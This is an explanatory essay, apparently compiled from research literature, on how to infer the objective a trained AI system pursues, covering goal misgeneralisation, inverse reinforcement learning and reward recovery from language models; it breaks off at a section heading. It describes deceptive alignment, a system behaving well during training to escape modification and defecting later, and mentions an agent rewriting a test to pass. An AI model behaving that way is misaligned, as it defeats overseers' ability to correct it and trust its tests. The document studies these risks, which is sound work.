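# How to find out what objective a trained AI system pursues

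## What is the objective of a trained system?

Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a score and running an algorithm that adjusts the system's parameters until it scores well. The score is the training objective. The learned objective is what the finished system acts to bring about. Developers do not write this objective into the code, so anyone who wants to know it has to infer it. It can differ from the training objective because systems with many different objectives can earn the same score. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, have studied this difference since before today's language models existed.

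### How training shapes a system

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, which in current systems is a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that observes the room temperature, turns a heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. The training algorithm then makes actions that led to reward more likely, and over many episodes the thermostat settles on something like "heat when the room is below 70". Formally, the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually giving later rewards somewhat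 less weight.

The reward changes the policy during training and is not used afterwards. If the owner later decided that 60°F was the right temperature, the thermostat would keep heating to 70°F until someone retrained it.

Language models go through more stages of training. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The resulting model does little except continue text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a pretrained Llama model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Developers next train the network on questions paired with good answers. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The standard method assumes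 that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores, so only the difference between the scores matters. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its behaviour at the start of this stage.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made this recipe standard. Its human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Developers have since added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether mathematics or code is right, and by 2026 several of them were training nine or more specialist models and merging their skills into one. A current model therefore has several training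 objectives, some of which conflict. Lambert describes the reward model's score as at best a proxy for what people want. Possible failures are easier to see in a system with one reward and a simple world.

### The agent that ran right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game, as a test for learning algorithms. A character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with deadly obstacles in between. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so trainers can give an agent as many different ones as they like, and the agent cannot rely on a memorised sequence of moves.

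In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play well on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random reachable places instead, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, jumping the obstacles as skilfully as before.

This is called goal misgeneralisation. In a new setting, the agent keeps its capabilities but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. This differs from an ordinary breakdown, in which the agent gets stuck or flails, and from a badly chosen reward, since the agent here was rewarded only for getting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, because otherwise the failure is one of skill.

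A coin in a random place often lies on the way to the exit, so an agent may collect it without pursuing it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which an agent trained in the same way as the original collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so the first agent's rate doesn't show that it pursued coins, even unreliably. The small difference may only reflect better dodging of monsters and lava.

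This happens because "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" call for the same moves in every training level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution of situations used in training. It proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation. Which objective the system learns then depends on the learning algorithm's bias towards some solutions over others, and partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values. Langosco and colleagues expect the system to learn the objective that is simpler to learn or that gives more frequent feedback along the way.

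Training on thousands of different layouts did not help, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. The result depends on whether training includes situations in which the candidate objectives lead to different behavior, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls distinguishing levels. In the paper's maze games, agents from almost every training regime tested did well on the non-distinguishing levels, so good performance there was almost no evidence of which goal an agent had learned.

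Language models can fail in the same way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which it had to evaluate an arithmetic expression with exactly two unknown variables, asking the user for each value first. When they gave it "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" The examples were consistent both with asking for unknown values and with asking any question before answering. For language models that act as agents, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that feedback can be ambiguous because it may reward the appearance of correct work, and that over a long task even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions before anyone notices.

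### Inner and outer alignment

Much of the field's vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimises for. It calls the training objective the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want. Inner alignment is the problem of making the trained system's own objective match the base objective. The CoinRun problem is one of inner alignment, because the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for getting the coin.

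Their definitions are stricter than this loose use suggests. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"), and the objective it uses in the search is its mesa-objective. Many networks may not search this way. A network could run right by something closer to reflex, with no search and no stored goal, and Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The broader term "learned objective" covers both cases.

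### What the word "objective" can mean

People who disagree about a system's objective are sometimes talking about different levels. Behaviour is what the system does on a given input, such as jumping. An intention is what it is trying to achieve in the present episode, such as getting over a pit. Motivation is the stable pattern behind its intentions across many situations, including which aims take priority over others. Suppose a coding agent rewrites a test so that its program passes. We know the behaviour, but the intention might have been to get a pass by any route or to correct a test that was wrong. Even if the agent intended to get a pass by any route, its motivation is still unclear. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists several candidates, including a bundle of habits that happened to be rewarded in training, a desire for reward itself, and a plan to gain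 long-term power by scoring well for now.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of claim it is to say that a system has an objective. One view is that the claim is a compact description of the system's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues, building on earlier work, give this view a mathematical form by comparing two explanations of a recorded path. Under the "agent" explanation, the path's probability is the average, over many possible reward functions, of the probability that a system pursuing that reward would take the path. Under the "device" explanation, the average is over fixed rules that have no goal. The path counts as goal-directed if it is more probable under the agent explanation.

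The paper tested this in a small grid world. For a policy that headed reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the negative logarithm of the path's probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Lower is better. This quantity also measures the length of the message needed to encode the path, so the agent explanation gave the shorter description. For a policy that got lost when its starting point moved, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device explanation was better. The paper acknowledges that the method does not scale. The sums quickly become intractable in large environments, and it is hard to say in advance how probable each possible objective should be.

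Compactness matters here because one can always define an objective that fits a thing's behaviour, by rewarding it for doing exactly what it does. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimising for that outcome. They define a system's behavioural objective as the objective it appears to optimise, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour) would recover.

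On the other view, an objective is part of the system's mechanism. Claims about mesa-objectives are of this type, since they concern the algorithm that the network runs. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) takes the related position that having a goal means being in a mental state that steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve the goal. Shah and colleagues' definition explicitly does not require any such internal representation.

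The two readings can give different answers about the same system, as they did for one trained on CoinRun. Its training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 game images and found high estimates at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. An accurate reading of the critic would therefore suggest that the objective is to reach the wall, while an accurate account of the play would suggest that it is to go right.

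*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues from difficulties like these that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a verdict on it only reflects how well some formal model fits the system. It adds that looking inside the network does not avoid the problem, because the investigator must first decide what counts as a sign of having goals. The argument is persuasive against attempts to say how goal-directed a system is in general, but less so when the choice is between two named objectives. "Reach the coin" and "move right" predict different paths once the coin is moved, whatever one thinks goals are.

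### Alike in training, different afterwards

A system that skilfully pursues the wrong objective can do more damage than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept incurring penalties, though it would have incurred none by standing still.

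That agent, like the CoinRun agent, reveals its objective as soon as someone changes the situation. Hubinger and colleagues described a possibility that is harder to detect, deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser has its own objective but understands the base objective and pursues it for as long as doing otherwise would get it modified. Their example is a robot that runs five times, with training after the first two runs only. Training rewards it for going to corner A, while its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot does best by going to A on the first two runs, because training then leaves it alone and it can go to B on the other three. If it went to B on the first run, training would correct it and it would go to A from then on, so it would reach B only once.

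They argue that three conditions must hold for this to happen. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the next parameter update. It must be able to model the fact that training is selecting it for some base objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end. A network that only plays CoinRun plausibly meets none of these conditions, which is why moving the coin is an effective test of it. A deceptively aligned system would pass any test it recognised as a test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that behavioural success becomes a weaker signal of alignment as systems grow more capable, but describes the evidence so far for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal.

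### Model organisms

A method for finding objectives has to be tested on a model whose objective is already known, which is not the case for ordinary language models. Researchers therefore deliberately train models to have a known flaw or objective. They call these models "model organisms", a term biologists use for species, such as the fruit fly, that they study in place of harder subjects. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal from researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for such "in vitro" demonstrations because there was almost no strong empirical evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as models that trick their own training process.

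An obvious weakness of this approach is that a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that narrow training leaves traces in a network's internal activity that help an auditor identify what the training was for. It also cites a finding that results from studying the internals of model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on how the organisms were made. It recommends checking that an organism's internal activity and written reasoning look natural before using the organism to test anything.

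### The kinds of evidence

Investigators have five kinds of evidence to work with, and the CoinRun agent can illustrate all but the last.

- Behaviour, meaning what the system does on the inputs it ordinarily meets. Here that is a record of completed levels.
- The training process, including its rewards and data. Anyone who knew that the coin never moved could have predicted the ambiguity before testing the agent.
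- Internals, meaning the network's parameters and activity, such as the critic's estimates.
- Interventions, in which the investigator changes the situation, the training or the network and watches what follows. Moving the coin is one, and opening the wall is another.
- Self-report, meaning what the system answers when someone asks about its aims. The CoinRun agent has no language to answer in, but a language model does.

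## What does behaviour alone reveal?

Someone who can only watch a system act has to infer its objective from its choices. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes this a mathematical problem by starting with a policy and searching for a reward, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of the research aims to let machines learn people's preferences by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent, and researchers have since tried it on language models.

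### The problem as first posed

IRL describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a discount γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A path with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

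In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had in mind both teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and finding out what reward a natural system optimises. They characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and this set is large. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because no policy can beat another if every path earns nothing. It also includes any other constant reward, as long as all paths are equally long.

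To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell proposed taking the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how they also used a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few states. A computer can solve the resulting problem efficiently. The choice is still a convention, since the rejected rewards fit the behaviour just as well.

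### Three models of how reward produces behaviour

To infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, an observer needs a behavioural model, which is a rule that gives the policy an agent with a given reward would follow. Three such models are common.

- An optimal agent takes only actions with the highest expected return.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. It takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βA(s, a)). Here A(s, a) is zero for the best action and, for any other, minus the expected return that the agent gives up by taking it. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it approaches optimal behaviour.
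- A maximum causal entropy (MCE) agent maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising between actions, with the bonus weighted by 1/β. Its choice probabilities have the same exponential form. The difference is that it values each action in the knowledge that it will also randomise later, while the Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it would act perfectly from then on.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains how to turn the MCE model into an algorithm. The observer picks some features of each step, such as distance covered or collisions, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm looks for a policy that has the same expected feature totals as the demonstrator and is otherwise as random as possible. It starts with some weights, computes the MCE policy for them, compares that policy's feature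 totals with the demonstrator's, and raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator accumulates more of. It repeats this until the totals match, and the final weights define the inferred reward.

The word "causal" means the bonus counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows at the time. A bonus for the randomness of whole paths would also count the environment's randomness and favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

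Allowing for mistakes rules out a constant reward for an agent that reliably heads to one place, because an MCE agent with a constant reward would act as randomly as possible. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constant-reward example wrongly suggests that no reward can ever be identified.

### What each model leaves undetected

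Even so, much ambiguity remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much remains when the observer has unlimited data and the right behavioural model. It lists the ways to change a reward without changing the agent's policy. Two kinds of change matter most.

One is potential shaping, which replaces R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the potential of state s, which can be any number but must be zero for states that end the episode. Suppose an agent at A can travel to B and then to C, where the episode ends, and γ is 0.9. The step from A to B gives a reward of 0 and the step from B to C gives a reward of 10, so the route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If B has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of zero, the step to B gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the step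 to C gives 10 − 5 = 5. The route is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.

If the agent can also take an exit at A worth 4, it prefers the route by a margin of 5 under either reward. A Boltzmann-rational agent would therefore take the exit equally often under both. The two rewards still describe different objectives, since only reaching C matters under one, while reaching B is worth nearly as much in itself under the other.

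The other alteration, redistribution over next states, changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average. Suppose that "left" leads to X or Y with equal chance, and that "right" gives a reward of 3. The reward for "left" might be 4 at both X and Y, or 8 at X and 0 at Y. The average is 4 in both cases, so an agent with either set of rewards goes left, and an observer can't tell from its choices which set it has, however long they watch.

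Skalse and colleagues proved that the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. The same is true of an MCE policy. An optimal policy leaves much more ambiguity, because it is consistent with every reward that makes the same actions optimal in each state, no matter how much better they are than the alternatives. Formally, a reward R₂ is consistent with the policy if there is some function Ψ(s), in effect a new value for each state, such that the expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) is at most Ψ(s), with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal under the original reward.

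The route to C shows why mistakes are informative. If the reward for the last step were 20 instead of 10, the route would be worth 18. An optimal agent would behave the same way, but a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 0.2 would take the exit about 6% of the time instead of 27%. An observer can infer the size of the rewards from this change only if they know β, because an agent with every reward doubled and β halved would make the same choices.

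These theorems assume that the observer knows the whole policy. An observer who sees only an agent's paths learns nothing about the reward for steps that the agent could never reach. This was the problem with CoinRun, where every training level had the coin at the right-hand end.

### When the ambiguity matters

For some purposes, it is harmless that more than one reward can fit the same behaviour. A developer who wants a machine to copy an expert in the same environment can use any reward that fits, because the expert's behaviour is optimal under all of them. The ambiguity becomes a problem when conditions change, because different actions may then be optimal under different rewards.

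Suppose the environment changes so that going left always leads to Y. An agent that gets a reward of 4 at both X and Y still goes left. An agent that gets 8 at X and 0 at Y now goes right, because going right gives it 3 and going left gives it nothing. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever the environment's probabilities change, redistributing reward in the old environment can give the inferred reward any expected value in the new one. The result holds only if the reward can vary with the next state. Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state and action, but an observer who assumes this rules out in advance that the agent cares where it ends up.

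Rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same optimal policies whatever the environment's probabilities, but their optimal policies can differ if the discount changes. If γ fell to 0.3, making the agent much less patient, the route from A would be worth 3 under the reward given only at C, and the agent would take the exit. Under the shaped reward, the route would be worth 4.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 6, and the agent would continue along it.

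Rewards that explain an expert's behaviour equally well may lead to different policies in a new setting. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose a criterion for choosing which of these policies to deploy. It helps someone who must act without knowing the objective, but it does not identify the objective.

### Watching in several environments

An observer can also learn more by changing the environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate ambiguity due to how a reward is written down from ambiguity due to too few experiments. They regard the first kind as superficial, since multiplying every reward by two, or adding a constant, changes no preferences. Better experiments can remove the second kind. They give an algorithm for an observer who may place the agent in any environment,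 and show that the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept. In a simple maze, the algorithm did much better than methods that used behaviour from a single environment.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that maximise return plus an entropy bonus. It proves that an observer can recover such an agent's reward up to a constant after seeing it act on that reward under two different discounts, or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for several experts who share a reward. In its setting, observing one expert in one environment is never enough, but observing two can be enough if their environments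 differ in the right way.

These results are encouraging for studying AI systems, because a developer can put a system into thousands of artificial situations, which nobody can do with a person. The results formalise what researchers did when they moved the coin. But each result assumes that the reward stays the same across environments and that the observer knows how the agent turns reward into action. According to the 2022 paper on multiple experts, people do not follow the idealised model it uses.

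### Goals or mistakes?

An example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows how much depends on that second assumption. Someone can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. After buying, they can still go home, or they can exercise, for a reward of −16 followed by a reward of 30 at the next step. They discount hyperbolically, as behavioural research suggests people do, so a reward t steps away gets the weight 1/(1 + t). At the start, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home.

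People with the same reward and discounting can behave differently depending on how they handle this reversal. A person who sticks to the original plan buys the membership and exercises. One who does not foresee the change of mind buys it but goes home instead of exercising. One who does foresee it never buys the membership. An observer who assumed ordinary rationality might conclude that the second person likes owning memberships.

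Knowing the form of discounting would not be enough either. Skalse and Abate proved that, in almost any environment where episodes have a limited length, the behaviour of agents that discount non-exponentially generally leaves their reward too ambiguous to predict what an exponentially discounting agent with the same reward would do. Observers often want that prediction because it shows what the person would choose if their preferences were consistent over time.

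Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about an agent's reward without knowing how rational the agent is. They split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. They assumed that the observer knows π completely, so watching the agent for longer or in other situations would add nothing.

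For any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward, since a planner can return π regardless of the reward it is given. Observing behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Whatever policy a machine adopted to serve the agent, it would do at least half as badly as the worst case under some possible reward.

The usual way out of such a result is Occam's razor. Many absurd theories fit any set of data, and scientists discard them because simpler theories fit too. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this does not work here. They measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and considered three absurd explanations of a policy:

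- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the policy anyway.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and it greedily takes the best-paid action.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing what the policy prescribes, and it always takes the worst-paid action.

Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward turns any program that produces both into one that produces the policy. The simplest explanation therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three absurd explanations adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are close to the minimum length.

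They then argued that the explanation people would accept is longer, because it would have to specify the agent's biases in detail. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to settle what counts as a bias, but cultures and individuals disagree about this, and even the same person's view changes from one occasion to another.

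This part of the argument is weaker, and the paper labels its conclusion a conjecture. An explanation can be long and still be the shortest one that accounts for the behaviour. If human brains contain something like goals and a planner, the shortest program for human behaviour might contain them too.

Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the correct planner and the correct reward describes an agent that wants the opposite of everything the real one wants, but fails to get it in a way that produces identical behaviour. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length, so a preference for simplicity gives little reason to choose one description over the other. Someone who relied on simplicity alone could infer the opposite of the agent's goals.

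The same problem arises for trained systems. An agent that runs past the coin may have the goal of reaching the end of the level. It may instead have the goal of getting the coin, along with a fixed false belief that coins are at the end. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every level, so moving the coin again would not distinguish them. Researchers prefer the first because the coin is visible on the screen and the agent deals competently with everything else it sees there. This preference is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about the agent's rationality that the experiment itself does not establish.

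### How much must the observer assume?

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inference. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, would settle the rest.

Even the very weak assumption that an agent does better than chance at getting what it wants rules out an agent that wants nothing and an agent that always does what it hates. It does not rule out an agent that wants only to follow its own policy, because that agent succeeds perfectly.

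Stronger assumptions rule out more candidate objectives, but they may be wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) review attempts to build known human biases, including hyperbolic discounting and risk aversion, into the behavioural model. They cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model led to smaller ones. They also cite an attempt to learn the behavioural model from data as a separate step, which ran into serious practical difficulties. They think no behavioural model of people will ever be completely right, so the important question is how much error in the model an inference can tolerate. AI systems need their own behavioural models, and human biases may not help predict a neural network's mistakes.

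### Scoring a policy against a candidate goal

An investigator often has a particular suspicion to check, such as whether a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for such cases, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Whereas IRL is used to infer which goal a system pursues, MEG measures how far a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a given goal. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Under the paper's definition, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming that it optimises that function.

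In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right, with equal chance, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The candidate utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation has three steps.

1. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, from always missing the cheese to always getting it, find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a family of model mice with the same goal and different levels of competence. In this case they are Boltzmann policies that differ only in β.
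2. Find the member of the family that best predicts the real mouse. It is the one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, with β = log 2. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's moves is −0.50.
3. Subtract the score of a random guess, which is log ½ = −0.69. The result is a MEG of 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. In a longer task the scores for the separate decisions add up, so the maximum is higher. For MDPs, the method finds the best β by repeatedly raising it when the real policy earns more utility than the model policy and lowering it when the real policy earns less.

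The main change MEG makes to the MCE method is the family of model mice. If one put a utility function into the ordinary MCE formula with β fixed, a mouse would seem more goal-directed when the utilities were written as +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, though nothing about the mouse had changed. Fitting β removes this effect, but it also makes the measure ignore the sign of the utility function. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a model mouse with a negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. This assumes that agents do not systematically defeat their own goals, which is the assumption needed to exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent.

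Any such measure must also avoid the trivial answer, as with the bottle cap, that everything maximises something. If the utility may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the top score, because it maximises a utility that simply rewards following that policy. MEG avoids this by letting the investigator choose which variables the utility may depend on and leave out the actions. The mouse's utility depends on whether it gets the cheese, not on whether it goes left or right. MacDermott and colleagues add that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would tell us little, since the text is the model's action. Penalising complicated utility functions would also avoid the trivial answer.

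The MEG score depends heavily on which variables the investigator chooses. A system that pursues something nobody thought to measure may score low, so a low score is weak evidence that a system has no goal. If an investigator suspects a goal but cannot say which, MEG can search over a class of utility functions and report the highest score. When a neural network defines that class, the search may miss the best function, so the reported score is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

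MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them and a wind that pushes it one square further up with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 at the goal, −10 at the cliff and −1 at every other square. They first replaced a growing share of a good policy's moves, from 10% to 90%, with random ones. MEG fell towards zero, both for the true reward and for the best utility that a small neural network could find.

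They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and computed an optimal policy for each version. MEG for the true reward fell even though each policy was optimal, because doing well on a reward is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it when many policies do well. MEG for the best utility the network could find stayed high. An optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. Taking the highest-scoring utility as the agent's objective would therefore give an objective that is too narrow.

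*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises this as a general objection. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and MEG cannot separate these goals unless each is precisely defined. The paper also objects that MEG assumes everything outside the agent follows fixed probabilities. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to predict the other, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. This counts against using MEG where AI systems interact with people and with each other. The first objection matters less where a test can separate the candidate goals. For example, replacing the cheese with other food might show whether the mouse wants cheese or only an end to its hunger.

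MEG also doesn't separate wanting a goal from being able to reach it, so a clumsy mouse that wants cheese scores lower than a skilful one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives a sense of how much this could matter. It compared the moves of language model agents in grid worlds with optimal moves. Accuracy fell as the grids grew and obstacles became denser, though nothing suggests that the agents cared less about the goal in a bigger grid.

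*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by measuring ability first. It tests a model on the component skills of a task, such as measuring blocks when the task is to build the highest possible tower. It then estimates how well the model could do the task if it used those skills fully, and compares that with its actual performance. A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model that measures badly may not build the highest tower, but it can still score 1 if it fully uses the skills it has. This replaces an assumption about rationality with a measurement, provided that the model shows its real abilities in the skill tests.

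MacDermott and colleagues point out a further limitation, which applies to any inference from recorded behaviour. MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour in the situations it has met. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores because that move can lead them to different parts of the environment. A goal may also predict well in one setting only because it coincides there with the system's real goal. The researchers suggest that it may be possible to tell the two goals apart by changing the system's circumstances and seeing which goal still predicts its behaviour. An earlier causal definition of an agent requires this test.

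## Can a reward function be recovered from a language model's outputs?

To apply inverse reinforcement learning to a language model, researchers must first describe writing as a series of decisions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the usual description, in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only adds that token to the text. A model that starts from "The color of the sky" might add "is" and then "blue". It stops when it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. A discount factor below 1 amounts to a preference for short answers. The description lacks a reward, because nothing in a text settles what an answer is worth the way a score does in a game.

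In some ways a language model is an ideal subject for recovering a reward function. An investigator who has the weights can compute the exact probability of every next token, and so knows the policy completely. If the model only writes text and uses no outside tools, each action leads to exactly one next state, which removes any ambiguity about how reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes. Potential shaping still leaves the reward function ambiguous, and it is still unclear how the model turns reward into choices.

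### A toxicity reward from two small models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used reinforcement learning to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The reward was a toxicity classifier's score with its sign reversed. The researchers then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs and compared the result with the original.

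The method follows Ng and Russell's idea of the widest margin. It pairs a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic one from the model before training, and looks for a reward function that scores the first well above the second. Pairs scored in the wrong order count more heavily against a candidate function. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers the original network uses to represent a text, so only the weights need to be fitted. The data were 2,000 labelled comments, half of them toxic, and 500 of the 2,000 were kept for testing.

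The best recovered rewards classified sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. These figures measure agreement with the toxicity labels, but the aim was to recover the training reward, which misclassified some sentences itself. On the test sentences, the larger model's recovered reward matched the training reward's classification in 72% of cases. A failed recovery that classified every sentence as harmless matched it in 64%. In 14.6% of cases, the recovered reward was right and the training reward was wrong. This would be an improvement in a toxicity filter, but it counts as an error here because the aim was to reproduce the training reward.

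The failed recoveries serve as a control. They came from runs in which reinforcement learning had barely changed the models' toxicity, and in those runs the reward recovered from the smaller model did no better than chance. The method therefore picks up something about the trained model's behaviour. However, it needs text already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so the investigator has to suspect the right property in advance.

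As a further check, Joselowitz and colleagues trained new models on the recovered rewards. On one benchmark, the smaller model's toxicity ratio fell from 0.056 to 0.041, compared with 0.042 under the original reward. The larger model's ratio fell from 0.068 to 0.061 with either reward.

The ambiguity that the theory predicts also appeared in the study. Sixty rounds of fitting on the smaller model produced sixty different reward functions. Eight of them classified text about equally well, but some gave large penalties to toxic sentences and others gave large bonuses to harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues count this variety as a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits the task, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know what the model is pursuing. For example, if refusing to answer earned zero reward, a system that sought the bonus would answer, while one that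 mainly avoided the penalty might refuse whenever a reply could be toxic.

### Taking a recovered reward apart

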